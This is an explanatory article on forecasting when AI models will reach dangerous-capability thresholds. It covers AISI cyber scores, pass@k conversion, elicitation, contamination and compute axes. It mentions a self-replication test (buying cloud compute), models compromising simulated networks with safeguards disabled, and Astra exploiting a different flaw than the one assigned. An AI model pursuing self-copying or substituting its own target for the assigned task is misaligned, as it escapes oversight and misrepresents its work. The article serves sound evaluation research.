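# Extrapolating dangerous capability test scores across generations of AI models

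## What the tests measure and what a projection claims

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has a skill that could enable serious harm, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on each new generation of models. Comparing scores across generations shows how quickly a skill is growing. Extrapolating means extending that trend to estimate when a model will reach a level that calls for action.

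The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which appeared in December 2025, the best models of late 2023 succeeded at "apprentice-level" cybersecurity tasks less than 9% of the time. In early 2024 the figure was just over 10%, and in 2025 it reached 50%. An apprentice here is someone near the start of a career in security. (AISI puts the experience at under one year in its summary and at one to three years in its glossary, so the label is loose.)

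Readers who see a score rise from 10% to 50% will want to know when it will reach 90%. AISI gives no date and warns readers not to treat its results as a forecast. The two scores alone cannot determine a date, because any estimate also depends on the forecaster's assumptions.

### From attempts to a pass rate

AISI's cyber tests include capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a short piece of hidden text, the flag. For biology, AISI asks the model for advice on a laboratory experiment that has run into trouble. Other language models grade the answer, and AISI compares the result with the scores of human experts. One of its autonomy tasks is to buy computing time from a cloud provider, which a model would need to do to copy itself onto new machines. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, so outsiders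 see only scores and general descriptions.

A task suite is a fixed set of such tasks that every model attempts. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. Three successes in ten attempts give that task a success rate of 0.3, and the average over all tasks is the model's pass rate. AISI measures the uncertainty in the pass rate by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the task success rates and n is the number of tasks. In a hypothetical suite of 50 tasks with s = 0.4, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, so a gap of three or four points between two models would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

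An average pass rate also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. One model with a 50% pass rate might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, while another might solve every task on half of its attempts. With ten attempts per task, the first model still solves half the tasks, but the second solves 99.9% of them (1 − 0.5¹⁰) if the attempts are independent. Evaluators call the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. An attacker who loses little by failing and can try again may care more about pass@10 than about the average.

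The pass rate also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, agent software and computing budget to draw out a model's best performance. AISI spent two weeks improving the agent software around one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. The improved software also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) that an unoptimized version needed. The 50% pass rate on apprentice tasks is therefore a result for certain models in a certain set-up, and AISI acknowledges that it may be underestimating what the models can do.

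The 50% is a frontier score, meaning the best result any model has achieved up to a given date, rather than the score of a typical model. AISI has tested more than 30 systems, and the frontier on its charts rises only when a new model beats the record.

### Why testers want a forecast

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety policies that tie decisions to test results. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the common pattern. A developer specifies in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, tests whether a model has them, and uses the results to decide on safeguards or further development. A level of dangerous capability specified in this way is called a capability threshold.

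OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

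Governments test AI models for their own purposes. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists policy decisions and cooperation with developers among the uses of AISI's findings. AISI sometimes works with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. Independent evaluators include METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

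All of these groups can measure only models that already exist, but responding to a bad result takes time. A safeguard needed during a model's development is of little use if work on it begins after the final test. OpenAI acted on this reasoning in late 2025. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company expected later models to continue on this trajectory and began planning as though each new one could reach High. The company changed its plans based on a projection from two scores, with no stated curve or date.

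Governments also need the lead time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) says the institute tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

Test builders also have to guess how capable future models will be, because a test that takes months to build should still be hard when it is ready. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

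### The four parts of a projection

To predict when the apprentice score will reach 90%, a forecaster needs a series of scores, a horizontal axis to plot them against, a curve to fit to them, and a rule for deciding which score counts as crossing the threshold.

Extrapolating the series assumes that scores rise only because models improve. That assumption fails if the tasks change, if solutions leak into training data, or if testers get better at elicitation. Even careful testers change their methods. AISI's April 2026 post on an Anthropic model, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, averages ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five runs from GPT-5 onward. Halving the runs makes each score a little noisier but doesn't bias it. AISI held the limit of 2.5 million tokens per run constant across the apprentice series. Raising that limit would have been more serious,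 because it would have increased only the newer models' scores.

Forecasters usually plot scores against release date. Extending that trend assumes that whatever drove past progress (money, chips, research ideas) will keep producing gains at a similar pace. Forecasters can instead plot scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. This assumes that compute predicts skill, and predicting when models will reach a given score then also requires a forecast of compute. The dates assigned to scores can also introduce error. AISI plots each model at its first release, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later, updated version. Those early scores may be too high for their dates, which would make progress look slower than it was.

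Choosing a curve means assuming how scores change between the points and beyond them. Suppose the 10% score dates from February 2024 and the 50% score from August 2025 (the months are placeholders). A straight line rises 40 points in those 18 months and reaches 90% after another 18. An exponential multiplies the score by five in the same 18 months. Since 90% is 1.8 times 50%, it gets there in about 6.6 more months (18 × ln 1.8 / ln 5). A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, here 100%.

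| Curve through 10% and 50% | Projected score, April 2026 | Projected date of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 68% | February 2027 |
| Logistic, from 0% to 100% | 73% | February 2027 |
| Exponential | 102% | March 2026 |

All three curves pass exactly through both scores, so the scores can't be used to choose between them, yet their projected dates for reaching 90% are almost a year apart. The line and the logistic give the same date only because 10% and 90% are equally far from 50%. The projected dates also depend on the placeholder months. If the 50% score were from October 2025, two months later than assumed, the line would reach 90% in June 2027, four months later.

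We can check these projections against one later score. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 85% on the apprentice tasks, close to several other leading models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The linear and logistic projections for that date were too low, and the exponential projection was already above the highest possible score. It may also be impossible for any model to reach 90%, for example if faulty tasks limit scores to 88%.

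The last thing to specify is the crossing rule, which defines when a score has reached the threshold. "Reaches 90%" could mean that one model's average score is at least 90%, that the average stays above 90% after subtracting the margin of error, or that a model solves 90% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. It could apply to any model in existence or only to publicly released models. These definitions could give crossing dates a model generation or more apart, so a forecaster who chooses among them after seeing the scores can make almost any forecast look correct.

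Every version of the rule also assumes that a model that reaches the chosen score has the dangerous skill. Real policies seldom rely on a single number to establish this. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that internal evaluations of the company's Astra model, together with expert assessments, meant it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. A forecast of a test score therefore predicts one piece of the evidence behind such a judgment. The better the test represents the harm, the closer the date a model reaches the score will be to the date it acquires the dangerous skill.

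### A 90% score and the ability to do harm

The apprentice tasks are a rough match for real attacks. AISI says that even its expert-level capture-the-flag challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. To simulate a real attack more closely, the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

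A forecaster who estimated this result from the pass rate would have badly underestimated the danger. If each of the 32 steps succeeded 85% of the time, independently of the others, the full chain would succeed 0.85³² of the time, or about once in 180 attempts. The measured rate was about fifty times higher. The steps are not apprentice tasks, a model that fails at a step can try another way, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the network, compared with 2.5 million on the apprentice tasks.

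Other differences can make test scores overstate the real-world danger. The network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Zero Energy is closer to such a target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and that its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. But AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so they could do more in the test than they would for a member of the public using the released product. Harm also requires a person who wants to cause it and has access to a capable model, and pass rates measure neither the intent nor the access.

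Developers can run tests that are closer to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes bottleneck assessments, which check for a specific skill that attackers need but lack, and threat simulations, in which, for example, novices attempt a long sequence of steps with and without a model's help. A score of 90% on these tests would be better evidence of danger than 90% on apprentice tasks. But they are slower and more expensive to run, so they yield fewer scores to extrapolate from. In May 2026, AISI had only two simulated networks, so it estimated its cyber trend from its large set of narrow, self-contained tasks.

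## Building a comparable series from published scores

Scores for a single skill are scattered across system cards (the safety reports that developers release with new models), blog posts from government institutes, benchmark leaderboards and charts with no table of values. Testers differ in which tasks they run, how many tries they allow and how much help they give the model. A forecaster who plots all the numbers together will mistake some changes in testing for changes in the models.

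Preparing the data takes five steps:

1. List every published score, including zeros.
2. Record the conditions of each test: the subset of tasks, the attempts allowed, the token budget, the tools, the agent software, the exact model version and who ran it.
3. Where conditions don't match, convert the score, split the series or discard the score.
4. Apply the frontier rule to what remains.
5. Write down each choice, so that others can check it or choose differently.

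A well-documented example is the data behind Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one ability score per model. The appendix to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains where the data came from and how the group processed them.

### The conditions behind each number

The table covers about half of the tests in the index. Here pass@1 means the average success rate of single attempts.

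| Test | What the score measures | Where the values came from |
|---|---|---|
| AISI capture-the-flag suites, four difficulty levels | pass@1, each level a separate benchmark | AISI's charts |
| AISI simulated networks | Average share of attack steps completed | AISI's paper, and a chart for newer models |
| OpenAI capture-the-flag, professional level | pass@12 | System cards |
| CVE-Bench (attacking flawed web applications) | pass@1 on 34 of 40 environments | System cards |
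| OpenAI simulated networks | pass@16 | System cards |
| SCONE-Bench (exploiting programs that hold cryptocurrency) | pass@8 | Anthropic's chart, and one value from its text |
| XBOW's web exploit test | Success odds, converted to a success rate | XBOW's chart |

Reading values off a chart adds a little error. On a chart 400 pixels tall that runs from 0% to 100%, misplacing a point by four pixels changes the score by one percentage point. That is small compared with the sampling error of a 50-task suite, but it matters more near the top, where going from 97% to 98% means a third fewer failures. XBOW, a security company, plots odds (successes divided by failures), which can be converted exactly to success rates. For example, odds of 4 mean a success rate of 4/(1 + 4), or 80%.

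Epoch AI converted results from AISI's simulated networks differently, dividing the average number of completed steps by the total. A model that averages 16 of 32 steps therefore scores 50%, even if it never takes over the network. Epoch AI had to leave out Claude Mythos Preview's result on the second network, Cooling Tower, because AISI did not publish the model's average number of steps. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. Three complete runs out of ten mean an average score of at least 30%, so the omission probably makes Mythos Preview's lead look smaller than it was.

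A model's name is not enough to identify the version tested. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) relayed AISI's finding that Mythos Preview took over the 32-step network in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. A later AISI post gave 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later snapshot of the same model. With only ten runs each, a gain of three or more successes would occur about one time in eight even if the two checkpoints were equally good. But only the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower. Epoch AI lists the two checkpoints as separate models, and attributes part of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 to people who had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker checkpoint.

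Who ran the test also matters. The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test long attacks. Before combining its scores, Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that results from different developers were comparable. Two of those results, for Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, were 0%. Leaving out zeros would remove the low part of the curve and make the skill seem to have started later and at a higher level.

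### Tests that change under the same name

The capture-the-flag scores OpenAI published for its models fell by more than half between April and August 2025, though the models' skill had hardly changed. OpenAI's April system card for o3 reports that the model solved 59% of professional-level challenges. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives 27% for GPT-5 in August.

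In July, OpenAI replaced the challenge set, adding recent challenges and removing tasks that were trivial or didn't test meaningful skills. Models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set, and the ChatGPT agent system card warns against comparing scores across the two sets.

The company also reran o3 and o4-mini on the new challenges, which gives a forecaster some basis for a conversion, but the published drop of 30–50% is too wide a range to be much use. o3's 59% would become 30–41% if the drop is relative, or 9–29% if the company meant percentage points.

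Epoch AI instead treats the original set (o3 and earlier) and the refactored set (GPT-5 and later) as two benchmarks with separate difficulties. This leaves fewer points in each series. Models tested on both sets can still link the two series, because comparing each model's two scores shows how much harder the second set is.

OpenAI's set of simulated networks changed more gradually. It had two networks in April 2025, five in August and eight in November, after OpenAI added four and removed one. In the November card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight (75%). GPT-5-Codex had passed two of the four that both models attempted (50%). Comparing 75% with 50% understates the improvement, because the newer model passed all four shared networks and failed only on harder ones that GPT-5-Codex had not attempted.

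A fixed subset causes less trouble. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 environments because it had difficulty porting the other six to its infrastructure, and it used the same number for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The scores are therefore reasonably comparable with one another, but much less so with a result on all 40. A model that solves 80% of the 34 could score anywhere from 68% to 83% on the full set, depending on how it does on the other six. Scores also depend on what the model is told. OpenAI gave its models neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code, and supplying either would make the test easier.

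### Converting scores from several attempts

Testers choose the number of attempts to suit what they want to know. OpenAI uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench because it wants to measure consistency, which helps an attacker avoid detection, and pass@12 on capture-the-flag challenges. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula gives these values when every task has the same p:

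| pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@12 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 46% | 56% |
| 10% | 57% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 94% | 99% | 99.7% |

If a model's success rate per attempt rises from 2% to 10%, its pass@12 score rises from 22% to 72%, but any improvement beyond 30% per attempt barely changes pass@12. A pass@k trend therefore rises earlier and flattens earlier than a pass@1 trend. Mixing the two metrics in one series distorts the trend even more. Switching from pass@1 to pass@12 between two equally skilled models that each succeed on 10% of attempts would add a jump of 62 points.

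Solving the formula for p gives p = 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k), which recovers pass@1 from pass@k only if every task is equally hard for the model. Real suites contain tasks the model nearly always solves and tasks beyond its ability, so a failed attempt makes another failure on the same task more likely. A pass@12 of 72% could come from a model that solves every task 10% of the time, or from one that always solves 72% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 could therefore lie anywhere between 10% and 72%, and the formula always returns the lowest value in the range.

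Converting scores between different numbers of attempts can produce large errors if the formula assumes independent attempts at equally hard tasks. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what compiled programs do without seeing the source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores as 55.9% with one attempt and 68.7% with four. The formula would predict 96% with four attempts from the one-attempt score. Working back from the four-attempt score, it would give 25% with one attempt, less than half the measured value.

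If the tester publishes how many attempts succeeded on each task, no such assumption is needed. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This estimate can still be noisy. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 trials on one of OpenAI's simulated networks, for a pass@12 of zero. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the same model had solved that network once in 30 trials, for a pass@12 of 40%. Nothing need have changed, since a model that succeeds once in 30 tries has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

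A metric's description can be ambiguous. For its capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI makes 16 attempts and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means picking the best 12, a task with a single success in 16 attempts scores 100%, whereas the standard pass@12 formula would score it 75%.

Epoch AI keeps pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16 scores as reported, without converting them to a common k, and lets the index estimate each test's difficulty. A larger k then makes the test look easier without making any model look more able, provided every model on that test had the same k. New results therefore have to use the same k as the existing scores on that test. On CyScenarioBench, Epoch AI lists a pass@1 of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The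 series should use the 59%, since it is comparable to pass@1, while the 90% of challenges solved at least once would exaggerate the gain.

When several system cards report different scores for the same model, Epoch AI uses the most recent. For ChatGPT agent, this rule would select the 30-trial result, which is the better estimate. But developers also update their models, and OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Plotting those figures at the original release dates makes the old models look too good and flattens the trend. Comparing models within one card reduces the problem of changing tests, but it doesn't remove the error from updated models.

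### Fixed or best available elicitation

Elicitation can change a score as much as a new generation of models does. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Their simple agent software, or scaffold, gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, and allowed at most 50 messages and two million tokens. The model scored about 33%, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Top scaffolds tend to use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug and writing tests.

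The researchers kept two series, one using only their own scaffold and another that added the best results from public leaderboards. The first gave a forecast of 54% for January 2026, and the second gave 87%. Which series to use depends on the purpose. With a fixed set-up, a rising score mostly reflects better models. The best available score is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve at the time, but it also reflects progress in agent software. That progress can be quick. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports gains on a set of entry-level hacking challenges over weeks of redesigning the agent.

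AISI runs its main cyber series with a simple, fixed scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The cap keeps scores comparable. It also compensates for tasks becoming too easy, because without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model solved all six every time.

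The cap lowers the scores of new models more than those of old ones. AISI's study of its simulated networks found that performance rises by a roughly constant amount each time the token budget grows by a given factor, with no sign of a plateau. AISI adds that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. A trend based on scores under a low cap therefore understates how fast the models' capabilities are growing. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, accepted a similar limit when it reported results at two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

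Different elicitation can change whether a newer model appears to have improved. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5. Irregular tested both models on its own challenges and found the newer one similar or slightly weaker, solving 26 of 41 compared with 29 for GPT-5. OpenAI attributes much of its result to compaction, a technique that lets the model keep working after it fills its context window (the text it can hold at once). Irregular's tests did not make full use of compaction. The tasks also differed, so compaction may not explain the whole gap.

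The best available series is better for forecasting when misuse becomes feasible, since attackers can choose their tools, while a fixed series is better for measuring how fast models improve. A forecaster can present both, but shouldn't switch between them partway along a curve. For AISI's networks, Epoch AI kept its series consistent by using only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, whose performance had levelled off well before its 10-million-token limit.

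### Dropped tests, refusals and leaked answers

Developers decide which results to publish, and their choices change between releases. In November 2025 OpenAI narrowed its capture-the-flag reporting to the professional level. In September 2026 it retired that test and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. These decisions are reasonable for a safety team, but they distort any average taken over whatever tests each system card includes. Replacing a test on which models score near the ceiling with one on which they start low reduces the average, so progress looks slower than it is. If a developer published only the tests on which its new model did well, progress would look faster than it is. Missing scores should be left blank, because a zero would record a failure that didn't happen.

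Refusals usually lower scores, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a test that counts every refusal as a failure measures that training along with the skill. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.33% on its 60-question test of the practical know-how involved in creating biological threats, or 90.00% if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as successes. Those figures correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 wrong ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, excludes refused questions. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, if all 16 were refusals. OpenAI's comparison level for this test is 80%, based on experts' most common answers, so whether Astra scores above or below it depends on how refusals are counted.

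If newer models refuse more often, counting refusals as failures flattens the trend and can reverse it. Counting them as successes inflates it, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The cleanest remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of every model in the series, which the developer has not trained to refuse, but developers don't always publish those scores.

Contamination means that a model has seen the answers, either in training or by looking them up during the test. It tends to steepen a trend because newer models train on more recent data, which is more likely to include published solutions. *Cybench* (2024) drew its hacking challenges from competitions held in 2022–2024. Nearly half of the challenges came after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of the tested models ended, so those models could not have trained on their solutions. A model with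 training data from 2026 could have trained on material about every challenge.

Astra's results on ExploitBench show how contamination can work. The benchmark tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that prior exposure inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and exploited that instead.

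OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, scored 11.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, and the scoring may differ, so Astra's drop from 100% on the first version to 39.0% does not directly measure contamination. But only the second version rules out memory of its flaws, and it still shows a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol.

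### Applying the frontier rule and documenting the choices

Pimpale and colleagues count a score as part of the frontier if no model released earlier has a higher one. This rule comes after the corrections because a single inflated score can exclude the real scores that follow. If o3's 59% had stayed in OpenAI's capture-the-flag series, GPT-5's 27% would fall below the frontier, and the next point would be GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76%, a rise of 17 points in seven months. On the new challenges alone, scores rose 49 points between August and November. Even that comparison starts slightly too low for a frontier series, because OpenAI found that o3 still did better than GPT-5 on the new professional-level challenges.

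Taking the best score also favors models that scored well by luck. If three models released together each have a true pass rate of 50%, and each measured score has a standard error of 6 points, the highest score will average about 55%. This bias grows with the number of models, so the frontier can rise only because testers evaluate more models in later years. Recording the standard error and the number of models tested lets readers check for this.

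Good notes also help reveal mismatches between sources. Epoch AI says its OpenAI capture-the-flag data comes only from configurations with web browsing, but OpenAI plotted only results without browsing for o3, because a model with web access could look up the answers. One of the descriptions must be wrong or refer to something else. ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, had 898 tasks in the index and 869 in the version that OpenAI ran on Astra. On ExploitBench, the index averages over attempts, while OpenAI gives credit for anything the model achieved in any of five attempts. Adding Astra's published percentages to the June data would therefore combine different task sets and scoring rules under the same benchmark names.

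Where a choice is debatable, the forecaster can repeat the analysis with the alternative. Epoch AI did this for ExploitGym, where some flaws can't be exploited. It assumed that 65% was the highest achievable score and found that any assumption of 50% or more led to similar results. The same check works for values read off charts, the treatment of refusals and the latest-card rule. How far each alternative moves the projected date is worth publishing along with the date.

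## Choosing the horizontal axis: release date or training compute

A forecaster with a comparable series of scores can plot them against release date or training compute. Release dates are public, and a trend plotted against them gives a projected date directly. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is much harder to find out. But it is one of the causes of rising scores, so a forecaster who has the figures can ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

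Pimpale and colleagues treat release date as a combined measure of better algorithms and growing compute, and a date-based trend projects both forward at their past pace. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (the 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold). Anyone who extends a date-based trend by three years therefore implicitly assumes that training compute will grow roughly another 125-fold.

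If compute has grown steadily and the forecaster expects that to continue, both axes give nearly the same date. The choice matters when the forecaster expects compute growth to change, or when the compute figures are wrong.

### Missing and inferred compute figures

Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into the most capable models. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's HAI institute, notes that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

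Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute for some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. It fits S-shaped curves of score against compute for models with known compute, then finds the compute that would match the other model's scores. These estimates help to identify models that may exceed a regulatory threshold, but they make a poor horizontal axis because a chart of scores against compute inferred from scores will show a relationship even if none exists.

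When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is about six months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Scaled training compute

Two models with the same training compute can differ in skill because their developers divided it differently between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Developers often "overtrain" a model, giving it fewer parameters and more data than would give the best performance for that compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. On a raw compute axis, an overtrained model sits further to the right than an efficiently trained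 model of equal skill. Several overtrained models in a row can make it look as though more compute has stopped improving scores.

Scaled training compute corrects for this. It is the least compute that would have reached the same loss under a scaling law, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Pimpale and colleagues use the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

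L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and the other constants come from fitting the law to experiments. To scale a model's compute, the forecaster puts its N and D into the law to get its loss, then finds the cheapest N and D that give the same loss. Writing l for L − E, the solution is

N = [A(α+β)/(lβ)]^(1/α) and D = [B(α+β)/(lα)]^(1/β)

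and the scaled compute is 6ND for this pair.

The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of raw compute. With Hoffmann's constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a model with 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with half as much compute, 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version on about the same amount of data, and the correction lowers its compute by only about an eighth. The larger model therefore has about 50 times the raw compute of the smaller one but nearly 90 times the scaled compute.

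Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared the training compute of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with the length of task each could complete. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within model families when they used raw compute, and 94.9% when they adjusted compute using a scaling law. Researchers have since refitted the law's constants, so anyone who publishes an adjusted compute figure should name the version they used.

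### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

Scaled compute covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, the stage that follows. Around September 2024, developers found effective ways to improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance to about a tenth.

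GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. On a chart of scores against compute, GPT-5 would appear above GPT-4.5 and to its left. Epoch AI adds that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. The models trained with the most compute often didn't have the best scores.

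A FLOP of reinforcement learning has a different effect from a FLOP of pre-training, so adding the two together doesn't fix the axis. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a separate S-curve to pass rate against reinforcement-learning compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests such an S-curve and a simpler log-linear law. In mathematics, extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they varied more in coding and planning. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate it doubles in about five weeks, so it could exceed the reliable range before the next model appeared.

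Projections based on pre-training compute can extend further ahead. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts of a 12-billion-parameter model's pass rate from models trained with as little as a hundredth of its compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. But those models all came from one family, whereas successive record scores on a dangerous capability test come from different developers using different methods.

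Reasoning models also use far more compute when they run. In an example from *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training, but much of the improvement came from letting the model write about 30 times as much reasoning. Training compute includes almost none of this extra run-time compute. A forecaster who uses training compute as the axis therefore also has to hold the run-time budget fixed, as AISI does with its token cap.

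### Fitting compute curves across developers

Researchers have tried to keep compute as the axis while allowing for differences between developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did so before reasoning models arrived. Rather than train new models of different sizes, they collected benchmark results for 77 public models from 21 families. They assumed that all families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them:

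S = θ log C + ν

Here S is a model's ability, C is its training compute, and θ and ν differ between model families. Scores on harder tasks follow an S-curve as S increases. Within families, the main measure of ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues restated each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. They predicted stronger models' scores from weaker models much more accurately with their ability measures than with raw FLOP. The approach also works for models whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4, because the ability measure comes from benchmark scores. As Pimpale and colleagues point out, however, researchers have to test models from a new family before they can make predictions for it. This seriously limits the approach's use for predicting the scores of models that don't exist yet.

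Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked a question closer to a safety tester's: how well could a model with a given amount of pre-training compute score after good post-training? They used about 7,000 model checkpoints, mostly open-weight (anyone can download and run them). For each of six benchmarks they fitted an upper boundary that should lie above 98% of the scores:

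q(z) = y₀ + H/(1 + e^−(a+bz))

In this formula, z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor, y₀ + H is the ceiling, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 54% on a hard mathematics test and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

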